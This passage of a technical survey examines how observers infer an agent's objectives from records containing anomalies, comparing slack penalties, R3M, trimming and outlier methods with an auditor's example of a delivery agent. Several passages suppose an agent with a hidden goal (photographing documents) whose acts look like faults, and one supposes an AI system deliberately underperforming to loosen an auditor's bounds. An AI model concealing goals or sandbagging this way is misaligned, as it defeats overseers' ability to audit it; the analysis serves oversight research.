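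So the linear penalty behaves like a median and the squared penalty like a mean. If the agent had crossed the room 30 times in 100, the linear fit would still give g = 1 for any C of at least 1/40, while the squared fit would fall towards 0.40. An observer who believes odd episodes are faults would want the linear version, because a fault carries no information about the gap. But the same insensitivity makes the linear fit nearly useless for measuring how strongly the agent prefers B, since the value 1 is just the margin the observer chose.

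A linear penalty doesn't limit the influence of every kind of anomaly, either. Suppose the log stores a whole shift as one episode, and during one shift a fault sends the agent through the room 95 times. That episode's feature counts are 95 times those of a single delivery, so it pulls with a force of 95C. Together with the 3 original crossings, it outweighs the 97 B deliveries, and the inferred preference is for A. Ratliff and colleagues weight each episode to correct for length. Dividing by length reduces the bad shift's pull to C and restores g = 1. The right weight depends on whether the 95 trips were 95 decisions or one fault that lasted the whole shift, which the optimisation can't determine.

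### Slack as a noise model

Pricing slack often amounts to assuming a noise model. To see the connection, drop the margin, so that the slack on an action is simply its shortfall, meaning the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. Boltzmann choice can be rewritten in terms of shortfalls:

−ln P(a|s) = β · shortfall(a) + ln Σ_b exp(−β · shortfall(b))

The first term is a linear slack penalty with weight β. The second term makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is largest when all the actions are equally good, so it penalises the zero reward, as the margin does in maximum margin planning. An observer who penalises every unit of lost value equally is therefore assuming something close to Boltzmann choice.

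The correspondence isn't exact for maximum margin planning, because its penalties don't convert into probabilities that add up to the same total for every reward. But it means that choosing how heavily to penalise slack is largely the same as deciding how careful the agent is, so observers can't use slack to avoid that judgement.

### Slack inside a preference model

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, put slack inside the Bradley-Terry model. They were worried about human annotators who mislabel comparisons through carelessness, bias or malice. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison i its own correction δ_i:

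P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y) + δ_i)

where x is the option the annotator chose. A large δ_i lets the model explain a strange choice without changing the reward. To stop it from explaining every choice this way, R3M charges λ|δ_i| for each correction. This is an L1 penalty, which tends to leave most corrections at exactly zero.

Write z for r(x) − r(y), the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. For a fixed reward, R3M chooses δ to minimise

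−ln σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|

A negative δ would make the observed choice less probable and cost something as well, so the best δ is never negative. For positive δ, setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − σ(z + δ) = λ, and therefore

δ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − z, 0}

Now substitute this back. When z is above the threshold T = ln(1/λ − 1), the correction is zero and the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)). When z is below T, the loss becomes

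λ(T − z) − ln(1 − λ)

which is a straight line in z with slope −λ. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, a comparison pulls on the reward gap with force 1 − σ(z), which approaches 1 for a very surprising choice. R3M caps that pull at λ. The corrections have disappeared from the problem, leaving a loss function that is gentler on surprises.

On the delivery record with λ = 0.1, the three A deliveries each pull g down with a force of 0.1. The 97 B deliveries balance them when 97(1 − σ(g)) = 0.3, which gives g = 5.78 instead of the Bradley-Terry estimate of 3.48. The implied crossing rate falls from 3 in 100 to about 3 in 1,000. Because R3M discounts most of the crossings, it would underestimate their future rate by a factor of ten if they were slips that occur at a steady rate.

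The effect is much stronger when the record is more evenly split. The table compares the estimated gap under four methods, using a large C for the slack penalties.

| Crossings in 100 deliveries | Linear slack | Squared slack | Bradley-Terry | R3M, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 3.48 | 5.78 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 3.11 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.24 |

The scales differ, so it makes more sense to compare values down a column than across a row. With 49 crossings in 100, the Bradley-Terry fit shows almost no preference. R3M treats nearly half the record as corrupted, so it still gives a gap of 2.24, which implies that the agent would cross only about 10 times in 100.

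A positive δ is also weak evidence that something went wrong. With λ = 0.1, T is about 2.2, so R3M gives a positive correction to every choice whose probability under the fitted reward is below 90%. That includes sensible choices between two options of similar value.

### What the R3M theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on R3M's error for a finite set of situations and actions. If at most s of the n comparisons are corrupted, and both the rewards and the corruptions are bounded, the squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order

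s/n + (number of state-action pairs)/n

If s is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data. That condition reasonably describes a few bad labels in a large dataset, but not a fault that occurs at a constant rate. If 3% of deliveries are glitches, s is 3 after 100 deliveries and 30,000 after a million, so s/n stays at 0.03. The paper's constant in front of s/n is at least 256, so the bound never falls below about 7.7. In the delivery problem, the estimated gap could be wrong by almost 2.8 without violating the theorem, however long the auditor watched.

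A more awkward problem is that the theorem's choice of λ makes every estimated δ zero. The theorem sets λ to 1/n in a formula that averages the likelihood, but not the penalty, over n comparisons. This is equivalent to λ = 1 in the per-comparison formula above. A comparison's pull in the Bradley-Terry model is always less than 1, so a cap of 1 never takes effect, and R3M reduces to a Bradley-Terry fit with bounded rewards. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the corrections improve the estimate, and the case for them rests on the experiments.

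Those experiments are fairly encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots from artificial preference labels and measured each robot's return as a fraction of what it achieved when trained with the true reward. At a medium noise level, with labels noisiest for close comparisons, the ordinary fit scored 0.67 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and R3M scored 0.85. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the ordinary fit scored 0.41 and R3M scored 0.65.

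They also flipped the labels on the most clear-cut comparisons, which is closer to the problem of grave anomalies. With 12.5% of labels flipped, R3M raised Ant's score from 0.75 to 0.82. With 25% flipped, the ordinary fit scored 0.21 and R3M 0.26, so neither worked well. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, R3M scored 0.90 against the ordinary fit's 0.94 when only 6.25% of labels were flipped.

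For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the corrections to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and asked Claude 3 Sonnet to compare its outputs with those of the starting model. The corrections raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarisation. With 800 prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the gains are only suggestive. Discarding suspicious comparisons and retraining did about as well on summarisation, at 62.6%, but worse on dialogue, at 55.1%.

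R3M gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation comparisons. Claude 3 disagreed with the human label more often on these than on the others, which is some evidence that positive corrections mark mistaken labels. But a label is mistaken when it disagrees with a standard that annotators are supposed to share. An auditor watching one AI agent has no such standard, because the agent's objective is what the auditor is trying to infer.

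### Efficiency indices in economics

Economists have used their own versions of slack for decades. They observe what a shopper buys at various prices and ask whether any fixed set of preferences could explain the purchases. If the shopper buys one bundle when another would have cost less, economists infer that the shopper prefers the first.

Suppose two goods cost 2 and 1, and a shopper buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second, spending 10. Later the prices are 1 and 2, and the shopper buys 2 of the first and 4 of the second, again spending 10. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 8, so the shopper apparently prefers the first bundle at the first prices and the second bundle at the second prices. No fixed preference fits both purchases if the shopper always wants more of each good.

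Sydney Afriat's 1973 efficiency index shrinks every budget by the same factor until the contradiction disappears. Here the factor is 0.8. With a budget of 8, the shopper could only just have afforded the other bundle, so neither purchase shows a strict preference. Economists usually take an index of 0.8 to mean that the shopper wastes up to 20% of their money.

Hal Varian's 1990 version gives each purchase its own factor. In this example, reducing one budget to just under 0.8 of its original size and leaving the other unchanged is enough. In 1985, Martijn Houtman and Julian Maks proposed deleting as few purchases as possible, a form of trimming that would remove one of the two purchases here. Neither method determines which purchase was the mistake, because the example is symmetrical.

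These indices correspond closely to different ways of penalizing slack. Afriat's index uses one slack value for the whole record, so it depends only on the worst contradiction and is the same whether there is one contradiction that bad or a hundred. Varian's uses a separate slack value for each observation. Houtman and Maks count the observations that need any slack at all. Bukharin and colleagues point out that their L1 penalty is a computationally convenient substitute for this kind of count. Applied to the delivery record, the Houtman-Maks method deletes the three crossings and keeps the other 97 deliveries.

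None of this explains why a contradiction occurred. The index is 0.8 whether the shopper misread a price, changed their tastes between the two trips, or bought the second bundle for someone else. Similarly, a crossing of the restricted room has a slack of 2 in the linear fit whether a server failed or the agent wanted to photograph documents. An auditor can use slack to find the episodes that the fitted reward explains badly, which can help in choosing which ones to investigate. It would be a mistake to treat a large slack as evidence of a fault, because a deliberate act in service of another objective would also produce a large slack.

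### When the noise is in the recorded decision

Slack can also mislead even when the anomalies are only noise. Inverse optimisation, the operations-research version of the problem, involves inferring the parameters of an optimisation problem from its observed solutions. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that two well-known slack methods are statistically inconsistent, meaning they can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

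In the setting that Aswani and colleagues studied, the noise shifts the decision itself, but slack methods measure how far a recorded decision falls short of optimal, in units of the agent's objective. A shift of a given size can produce a large shortfall in one situation and almost none in another, so adding up the shortfalls gives a biased estimate.

A made-up example with the delivery robot shows how this happens. The agent prefers to travel at θ metres per second in narrow corridors and 2θ in wide ones, and its cost is half the squared difference between its actual and preferred speeds. It always obeys a speed limit of 1.2. If the true θ is 1, the agent drives at 1.0 in narrow corridors and at the limit in wide ones. A faulty speedometer adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, so the log contains readings of 0.9 and 1.1 in narrow corridors and 1.1 and 1.3 in wide ones, all four equally often.

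The observer now looks for the θ that minimises the total shortfall of the recorded speeds. In narrow corridors, the readings favour θ = 1. In a wide corridor, a reading of 1.1 looks slower than the limit allows, and this shortfall grows with the speed the agent is assumed to prefer. A reading of 1.3 is closer to the preferred speed than the limit allows, so it has no shortfall and doesn't offset the error from the 1.1 reading. The best fit is therefore θ = 0.9, and recording more deliveries wouldn't change it.

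Aswani and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between the recorded decision and the decision that would be optimal under each θ. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 1, because the predicted speed in wide corridors is 1.2 for any θ of at least 0.6, so those corridors stop influencing the estimate. They proved that the method is consistent when the noise averages to zero and is independent of the decision, and when different parameters lead to different decisions. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One of their two algorithms, which searches over parameter values, is practical for only about four or five parameters.

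Control engineers face a related difficulty with limits like the one on speed. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, start from a standard method that checks whether a recorded trajectory satisfies the conditions for an optimum. Under those conditions, a limit can influence a decision only if the decision is exactly at the limit. With continuous noise, a recorded value is almost never exactly at the limit, so the method behaves as if there were no limits.

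In the speed example, the readings of 1.1 and 1.3 in wide corridors would look like free choices, and a least-squares fit would give θ = 0.68. The observer would mistake a speed limit for a preference for driving slowly. Treating every reading above the limit as exactly at the limit raises the estimate only to 0.70, because the readings of 1.1 still look like free choices.

Rickenbach and colleagues move each limit into the objective as a penalty for exceeding it, and smooth the penalty according to the size of the measurement noise. A reading slightly below the limit then counts partly as a reading at the limit. The noise determines how much to relax the limit, so the observer doesn't have to choose the amount.

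The smoothed penalty was tested on three simulated systems, with ten repetitions of ten demonstrations each. With 5% noise, the average error on a simple vehicle model was 373 for the standard method, 3.19 for the method that moves readings beyond the limit back to it, and 0.25 for the smoothed penalty. For a pendulum, the errors were 8.60, 8.50 and 0.86. For a mass on a spring, the smoothed penalty was slightly worse than moving readings back to the limit, at 0.48 against 0.39. It also worked when the length in the vehicle model was wrong by up to 5%.

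This method helps an auditor with borderline cases. If the position sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres and the log shows the agent 5 centimetres inside the restricted room, the agent may have been driving along the boundary. But the method assumes that the observer knows the limits and that the agent obeyed them, so it doesn't help when the agent drives straight through the middle of the room.

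### Fixed limits on suboptimality

An observer can cap slack instead of penalizing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assigns each demonstrator k a declared bound ε_k and keeps every reward under which that demonstrator's average shortfall is at most ε_k. With several demonstrators, it keeps only rewards that satisfy every bound, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set of candidates but never enlarge it.

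The paper fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so g in the delivery problem must lie between −1 and 1. The record's average shortfall is 0.03g if the agent prefers B and 0.97|g| if it prefers A. With ε = 0, only g = 0 is allowed, as in the exact-optimality fit. With ε = 0.01, g can be anything from about −0.01 to 0.33. With ε = 0.03, it can be anything from about −0.03 to 1, which includes every reward that favours B and very few that favour A. All three settings allow g = 0. To choose among the allowed rewards, the paper suggests the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy.

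This approach has an advantage when most demonstrators make the same mistakes. In one experiment, a 20 × 20 grid contained 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the amount by which the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which favours rewards that make frequent actions look good, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

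The paper reports a similar pattern with a language model. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the other four, so only a minority used each tool correctly. The researchers trained a model to score responses and checked how often it ranked a correct response above one with an error. The feasible-set method averaged 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward. A linear slack penalty would have similar trouble because it tends to favour the majority's behaviour.

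The observer has to supply the bounds, and a bound that is too small excludes the true reward. With ε = 0.01, for example, the observer would rule out an agent that strongly prefers B and crosses 3% of the time by accident. The paper's recovery guarantees assume that the bounds never exclude the true reward, and the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that suitable bounds may be unavailable in practice. It suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but an auditor with no independent measure of the agent's objective would have little to validate against.

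An auditor might be able to estimate a bound for an AI system by giving it an explicit goal and measuring how far short it falls. This would help if the system is about as competent at pursuing its own objective as at pursuing an assigned one. But if the system deliberately underperformed on the test, the bound would be too loose and would fail to rule out some rewards that it should.

For large problems, the paper replaces its fixed limits with penalties for exceeding them, including squared ones, so the observer has to choose penalty weights for slack after all.

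### Soft constraints that the agent itself obeys

In all of these methods, slack is part of the observer's fit. A separate line of research uses "soft constraint" to mean a rule of the agent's own that it will break under some circumstances. The two are easy to confuse because either can explain an agent that usually avoids the room and occasionally enters it.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. They assume the observer already knows the agent's ordinary reward, and use maximum-entropy IRL to estimate an additional penalty for each kind of violation. In their test grids, the reward is −4 for each move, +10 for reaching the goal and −50 for breaking a constraint. Moves fail 10% of the time, so a demonstrator can break a constraint by accident.

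The method can also convert each penalty into a probability that a constraint exists, based on how large the penalty is relative to the spread of the learned rewards. Glazier and colleagues report that it recovers hard constraints about as well as earlier methods do, and that it also handles soft constraints and unreliable moves. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) presents the same technique.

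*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) defines a soft constraint as a limit that holds on average. For example, an agent might use no more than 3 units of energy per trip on average, but exceed 3 on some trips. The algorithm alternates between finding the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint and changing the constraint so that the policies found so far average more of the limited quantity, while the demonstrator's average stays within the limit. When the process works, the only remaining policy behaves like the demonstrator.

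Gaurav and colleagues also assume a known reward, because it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint or pursuing a different reward. This assumption is a serious restriction for an auditor. If the auditor assumes the delivery agent's only objective is to save time, any other objective it has will appear in the results as a constraint.

With that assumption, the delivery record has two new explanations. Suppose each minute lowers the agent's reward by 1 unit, so route A saves 1 unit. Under the maximum-entropy model used by Glazier and colleagues, a crossing rate of 3% then implies a penalty of about 4.48 units for entering the room. The crossings are still random choices, but they become more common as the time saving grows.

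Under Gaurav and colleagues' definition, the agent might be allowed 3 crossings per 100 deliveries. Since each crossing saves a minute, the best policy uses the whole allowance. All 100 choices are then optimal, and the three crossings are deliberate. However, an agent that never meant to cross but slipped 3% of the time would produce the same record, so an observer using this method could mistake its slip rate for an allowance.

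Changing the time saved would help separate these explanations. If route A saved two minutes instead of one on every delivery, the agent with a penalty of 4.48 would cross about 8 times in 100. The agent with an allowance would still cross 3 times, and so would an agent with a constant slip rate. To distinguish the last two, the auditor could make route A save ten minutes on a few deliveries and one minute on the rest. The agent with an allowance should use its crossings on the ten-minute deliveries, while the agent with a constant slip rate should cross at the same rate on all of them.

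## Treating anomalies as outliers

Slack can limit how much an odd episode affects the estimate, but the observer has to set the penalty for slack in advance. Other methods estimate how much to trust each episode while they estimate the reward. They treat odd episodes as outliers, meaning observations that don't follow the model that holds for the majority. In the delivery record, the three trips through the restricted room are outliers, and they would still be outliers if the agent had planned them.

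### A reliability for every action

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) modifies Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which applies one Boltzmann coefficient to the whole record, by giving each observed action its own coefficient α between 0 and 1. An action with α = 1 counts fully as evidence about the reward. At α = 0, all available actions are equally probable under every reward, so the observed one carries no information. The method therefore has to estimate α for each action as well as the reward.

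To do this, it needs a prior on the weights. Zheng and colleagues had in mind what they call sparse noise, where most behaviour is close to optimal and a little of it is badly wrong. A suitable prior holds most values of α near 1 but puts up little resistance when an action calls for a value near 0. They couldn't easily find a well-known distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they wrote

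α = exp(−γ²)

and put the prior on γ, which can be any real number. When γ is 0, α is 1, and as γ moves away from 0 in either direction, α falls towards 0. Their prior on γ is a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−b|γ|). It has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

A Gaussian prior would make the computation easier, but its tails are much shorter. The table shows how many nats each prior subtracts from the log-probability as α moves away from 1. It uses b = 1 and, following Zheng and colleagues, gives the two densities the same height at γ = 0.

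| Reliability α | Laplace penalty | Gaussian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 3.62 |
| 0.0001 | 3.03 | 7.23 |

The Gaussian prior imposes a small penalty for reducing the weight of many actions slightly, but a large one for ignoring a single action almost completely. Sparse noise affects only a few actions, so it requires a prior that favours ignoring those few and leaving the rest at full weight.

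The fitting procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the reward fixed and estimate the reliability of each action. An action that loses a lot of value under the current reward gets a low α.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and re-estimate the reward, giving less weight to actions with a low α.

It repeats these steps until the reward stops changing. The first step has no exact formula, so Zheng and colleagues rewrote the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances and approximated the answer by sampling. This took fewer than 80 samples on average. For the second step, they used Ramachandran and Amir's random walk over rewards.

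The choice of prior strongly affects how much influence the grave act on delivery 101, with its value loss of 20, has on the fit. In an ordinary Boltzmann fit with two actions, such an act has a pull of almost 1 on the value gap. If we use the single most probable γ, rather than averaging over γ as Zheng and colleagues do, the Laplace prior gives the act a reliability of about 0.02 and reduces its pull to 0.013. The Gaussian prior gives it a reliability of about 0.05 and a pull of 0.039, three times as large.

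### Gridworlds and taxis

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method in gridworlds where each square has a random penalty and the agent tries to reach an exit with a low total penalty. They simulated many agents and made a random 10% of the trajectories anomalous. α averaged 0.1 in the anomalous trajectories and 0.9 in the rest. They estimated one reliability per trajectory, rather than one per action, to make anomalous trajectories easier to detect.

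Compared with the Gaussian version and the original Bayesian method, the Laplace version recovered rewards closer to the true ones, ranked actions better, and separated anomalous trajectories from normal ones more clearly. But Zheng and colleagues had tuned its settings carefully, and the anomalies came from the same formula that the method assumes. The anomalous agents had the same reward as the others but chose more randomly.

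The second experiment used taxi trips in an area of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues selected over 3,000 trajectories and held back 15% for testing, all of them trips with passengers. About 10% of the training trajectories were either trips without a passenger or obvious detours that people had labelled. They aimed to learn the penalty each road segment carries for a driver who is taking a passenger somewhere efficiently.

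The Laplace version predicted the held-out trips best. Its typical negative log-likelihood was around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of about 96% for each of the driver's choices. It was also the best of the three methods at detecting trips without passengers in training sets from four different days.

These results are good evidence that the method can recover the majority's reward from a contaminated record. However, the drivers whose behaviour it discarded as noise had objectives of their own and may have pursued them competently. Zheng and colleagues explain that a driver without a passenger is trying to find one quickly, which calls for a very different route. They also describe fraudulent drivers who deliberately take detours to make more money.

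The method separates trips by how common they are, so it cannot distinguish deliberate acts from accidents. If nine in ten of the training trips had been searches for passengers, it would presumably have learned the costs that matter in a search and treated trips with passengers as noise.

Its model of unreliability also can't distinguish random choices from consistently worse ones. A driver who chose at random would take the slower of two roads about half the time. One who takes the slower road at ten junctions in a row probably has a reason or a consistently wrong map, since this would happen by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. But α can't go below 0, so the worst the method can conclude about either driver is that they chose at random.

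Robotics researchers have deliberately constructed similar cases. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), 30 of 130 demonstrations carry an object towards the wrong release point, and in a simulated pushing task 80 of 286 push a block towards a mirror image of the goal. The paper distinguishes these coherent wrong behaviours from random noise and studies how to make a trained robot forget them once someone has identified the bad episodes. An auditor would still have to identify those episodes.

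### Trimmed likelihood

Instead of giving each observation a graded weight, trimmed maximum likelihood either keeps it or drops it. The observer chooses a share ε to drop, and the method looks for the reward parameters θ and the subset S of observations that fit each other best:

θ̂ = argmax_θ max_S Σ_{n∈S} log P_θ(o_n), where S contains (1 − ε)N of the N observations

Checking every subset is impractical for all but the smallest records. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) describes a simple method that again alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the (1 − ε)N observations that are most probable under the current θ, and the second refits θ to them. This search can settle on a solution that isn't the best overall.

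In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) use trimming to learn a reward from pairwise comparisons when an attacker may have altered a share ε of them. They start with the reward parameters θ at zero, limit the length of θ at every step, and stop when the fit barely improves. They then train a policy on the estimated reward, using a planning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

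On the delivery record, trimming produces these Bradley-Terry estimates:

| Share trimmed | Crossings kept | Estimated gap | Implied crossing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.48 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2 | 3.88 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 1 | 4.57 | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0 | no finite value | 0 |

Trimming 3% deletes every crossing, so the estimate grows without bound unless the observer caps it. A cap of 5 gives an estimate of 5, and a cap of 10 gives an estimate of 10. An estimate of 10 implies one crossing in about 22,000 deliveries.

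The auditor's choice of ε therefore determines whether they conclude that the agent occasionally enters the room or never does. Goodness of fit can't guide this choice, because removing any crossing improves the average fit of the remaining deliveries. The auditor needs outside evidence of how common faults are, such as the server's failure log. Even with that evidence, the auditor knows only how many episodes to remove. Trimming removes the worst-fitting episodes, which may not be those in which the server failed.

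### What the trimming guarantee requires

Mandal and colleagues prove that the policy they train performs nearly as well as the best one, as measured by the true reward. Part of the remaining loss comes from the planning method, and the rest comes from error in estimating the reward. This second part is almost proportional to ε, and more data doesn't remove it. The "true reward" here is the one behind the uncorrupted comparisons, so the theorem assumes that the altered minority carries no information about the objective.

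The theorem also assumes uniform coverage, which means that the compared options must differ often enough in every feature that could matter. This variation must be at least 5ε. If features are scaled so that a yes-or-no feature changes by 1 and a trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1, each feature must differ between the two options in at least 5ε of the comparisons, or 15% when ε is 3%.

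A rarely expressed goal can easily fail this condition. Suppose the delivery agent crosses the room to photograph documents, and documents lie open there on only 3 days in 100. The feature "passes open documents" then differs between the routes on 3% of deliveries. An auditor who sets ε to 3% gets no guarantee about how much the agent values open documents.

Mandal and colleagues also give algorithms for records with weaker coverage, but the bounds are looser. One bound is proportional to √ε, where ε is the corrupted share, and another, for small ε, to ε^(1/4). Halving ε lowers the first by only 29% and the second by only 16%. Without uniform coverage, the estimated reward might be far from the true one, so these algorithms keep a set of plausible rewards and choose a policy cautiously with respect to that set.

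The alternating search works only if the corruption is confined to the preference labels. Since an attacker might also alter the descriptions of the trajectories, Mandal and colleagues first filter the comparisons by their features. In an audit, this filter could remove an agent's behaviour in an unusual situation before the method uses any information about what the agent chose.

### Contamination and the breakdown point

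Statisticians call a dataset contaminated when it mixes good data with data from another source, about which they assume little or nothing. In Peter Huber's version, each observation is corrupt independently with probability ε. Mandal and colleagues use his name for a harsher version, in which an attacker inspects all N observations and then alters up to εN of their choice.

The difference matters when setting ε. If each of 100 deliveries independently has a 3% chance of a fault, more than three will have faults about 35% of the time. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adjusts a trimmed mean, an average that limits the effect of extreme values, to allow for this uncertainty about the count.

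The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupt observations that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose nine deliveries took 5 minutes each and a faulty clock recorded the tenth as 5,000 minutes. The mean is 504.5 minutes, but the median is still 5. However long the record is, one corrupt entry can move the mean by any amount, while about half of the entries must be corrupt to do the same to the median.

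*Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) uses a median in this way for the logs of language-model agents. It lists tool failures, corrupted outputs and adversarial prompts (inputs that someone has written to make a system misbehave) as sources of bad episodes. The method divides the log into blocks, measures how badly a candidate set of parameters fits each block, and judges the candidate by the median block. The bound on its error contains the factor

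1 / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the share of corrupt blocks. The factor is 2 when a quarter of the blocks are corrupt, 10 at 45% and 50 at 49%, and it becomes infinite at one half.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the size of the blocks. If we divide the 100 deliveries into 20 blocks of 5, and the three crossings fall in separate blocks, 15% of the blocks contain a crossing and the factor is 1.43. If we use 5 blocks of 20, the crossings could fall in three of the five blocks, and the guarantee would no longer apply even though 97% of deliveries were normal.

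The problem with the taxis also applies to the list of sources. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a web page may be deliberately serving whoever wrote the instruction. An engineer estimating how the agent normally behaves may be right to exclude that episode, but an auditor would want to know about it.

Without further assumptions, no estimator can reliably identify an agent's preference when more than half of the record may be corrupt. Suppose a record contains 60 deliveries by route A and 40 by route B. The agent might prefer A, with 40 entries corrupt, or prefer B, with 60 entries corrupt. The record is the same in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in one of them.

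Extra information can break the tie. For example, an engineer might have watched ten of the deliveries, or the auditor might know that faults can only send the agent along route A. The feasible-set method in the portal experiment worked even when most demonstrators misused each portal, but it needed the observer to supply limits on how suboptimal each demonstrator was.

The assumption that faulty episodes are a minority needs special care when an auditor pools records from several copies of one AI system. Twenty-five taxi drivers are unlikely to develop the same fault on the same day, but one bad update could cause this in twenty-five copies with the same weights and software. The faulty episodes might then be the majority.

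### Restoring demonstrations

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to repair outliers instead of discarding them. They want a robot to imitate demonstrations in which some of the recorded states and actions contain noise. They assume that at least half of the data is clean, and their method has four steps:

1. Train neural networks to compress and reconstruct the recorded states and actions.
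2. Score each compressed state and action by how isolated it is from its nearest neighbours, and label the less isolated half as clean.
3. Train diffusion models, which learn to remove noise gradually, on the pairs whose state and action both look clean.
4. Use the models to restore a suspicious action from its state, or a suspicious state from its action. Discard pairs in which both look suspicious.

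In the main experiments, the demonstrators were AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues added random noise to their records. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object, each state and each action had a 20% chance of corruption. Ordinary imitation succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% for imitation of the restored data. With 40% corruption on a task in which a robot hand rotates a block, success rose only from 45.6% to 51.7%.

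Chen and colleagues recognised that a rare action isn't necessarily a bad one. Most of a pick-up demonstration is arm movement, and the grasp takes up little of the record, but the task fails without it. They therefore compare each point with its neighbours as well as using reconstruction error. In a separate comparison of filters on the pick-up task, reconstruction error alone gave a success rate of 86.0%, neighbour comparison alone 76.8%, and the combination 91.8%.

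They also varied the share of data that the method trusts:

| Share trusted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53.8% |
| 70% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 40% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 3.0% |

Trusting too little is far worse than trusting too much, which lets noise into the training data. With too little trust, the robot's success rate collapses below 50%, plausibly because the filter starts to remove steps that the task needs. An auditor who filters a log too aggressively has no comparable success rate to reveal the mistake.

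Unlike trimming, restoration can also leave the auditor with a log that no longer records what the agent did. If the auditor applied it to the delivery log and it worked as intended, the three crossings would become ordinary trips by route B. The result might still be a useful lesson for another robot.

### Corruption budgets

Some recent theory limits the total amount of corruption instead of its share. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, study an observer who must predict each choice before seeing it. In round t, the observer sees the available options, recommends one, x̂_t, and then sees the expert's choice, x_t. If w* is the expert's objective, written as a weight for each of d features, the observer's regret after T rounds is

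R_T = Σ_t w*·(x_t − x̂_t)

Total regret adds up how much worse the recommendations were by the expert's own standard. After a wrong recommendation, the algorithm moves its estimate of w* towards the features that the expert's choice had more of, taking smaller steps in directions where it has already learned a lot. This keeps total regret below a constant multiple of d, however many rounds there are.

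This result requires only that each of the expert's choices be at least as good as the observer's recommendation, so the expert need not be optimal. Cai and colleagues count a round as corrupt when the expert's choice is worse than the recommendation by the expert's own objective, and they write C for the total value lost in those rounds. They prove that regret is then at most of order d + C, so a few bad rounds add regret at most in proportion to the value lost in them.

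The observer must supply an upper limit on C in advance, although the algorithm can tolerate corruption up to about the size of d without one. The observer needs this limit because the algorithm keeps regret finite by taking smaller and smaller steps, so its estimate can move only a limited total distance. If corrupt rounds push the estimate too far in the wrong direction, it can never get back, and the algorithm then loses value at a steady rate even if every later choice is uncorrupted.

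Like the R3M bound, this bound suits a single burst of faults better than a persistent fault, because a persistent fault would make C grow with the number of deliveries.

The choice of features also matters. If the auditor's list includes travel time and restricted rooms but not documents, a trip to photograph documents appears to rank below route B under the agent's own objective, so the auditor would attribute the trip to C as if it were a fault.

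Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a budget in a setting where rare bad outcomes matter most. They judge a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction q of episodes. In each of K episodes, a person compares what the policy did with a fixed reference, and an adversary can flip at most C of the answers. Their regret bound has two main terms:

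(d/κ)·√(K/q) + dC/(κq)

where κ measures how strongly the answers respond to differences in reward. An observer concerned with the worst 5% of episodes sets q to 0.05. Compared with judging by the overall average, this multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the corruption term by 20. A flipped answer can do this much harm because an error about the worst episodes carries up to 1/q times its usual weight.

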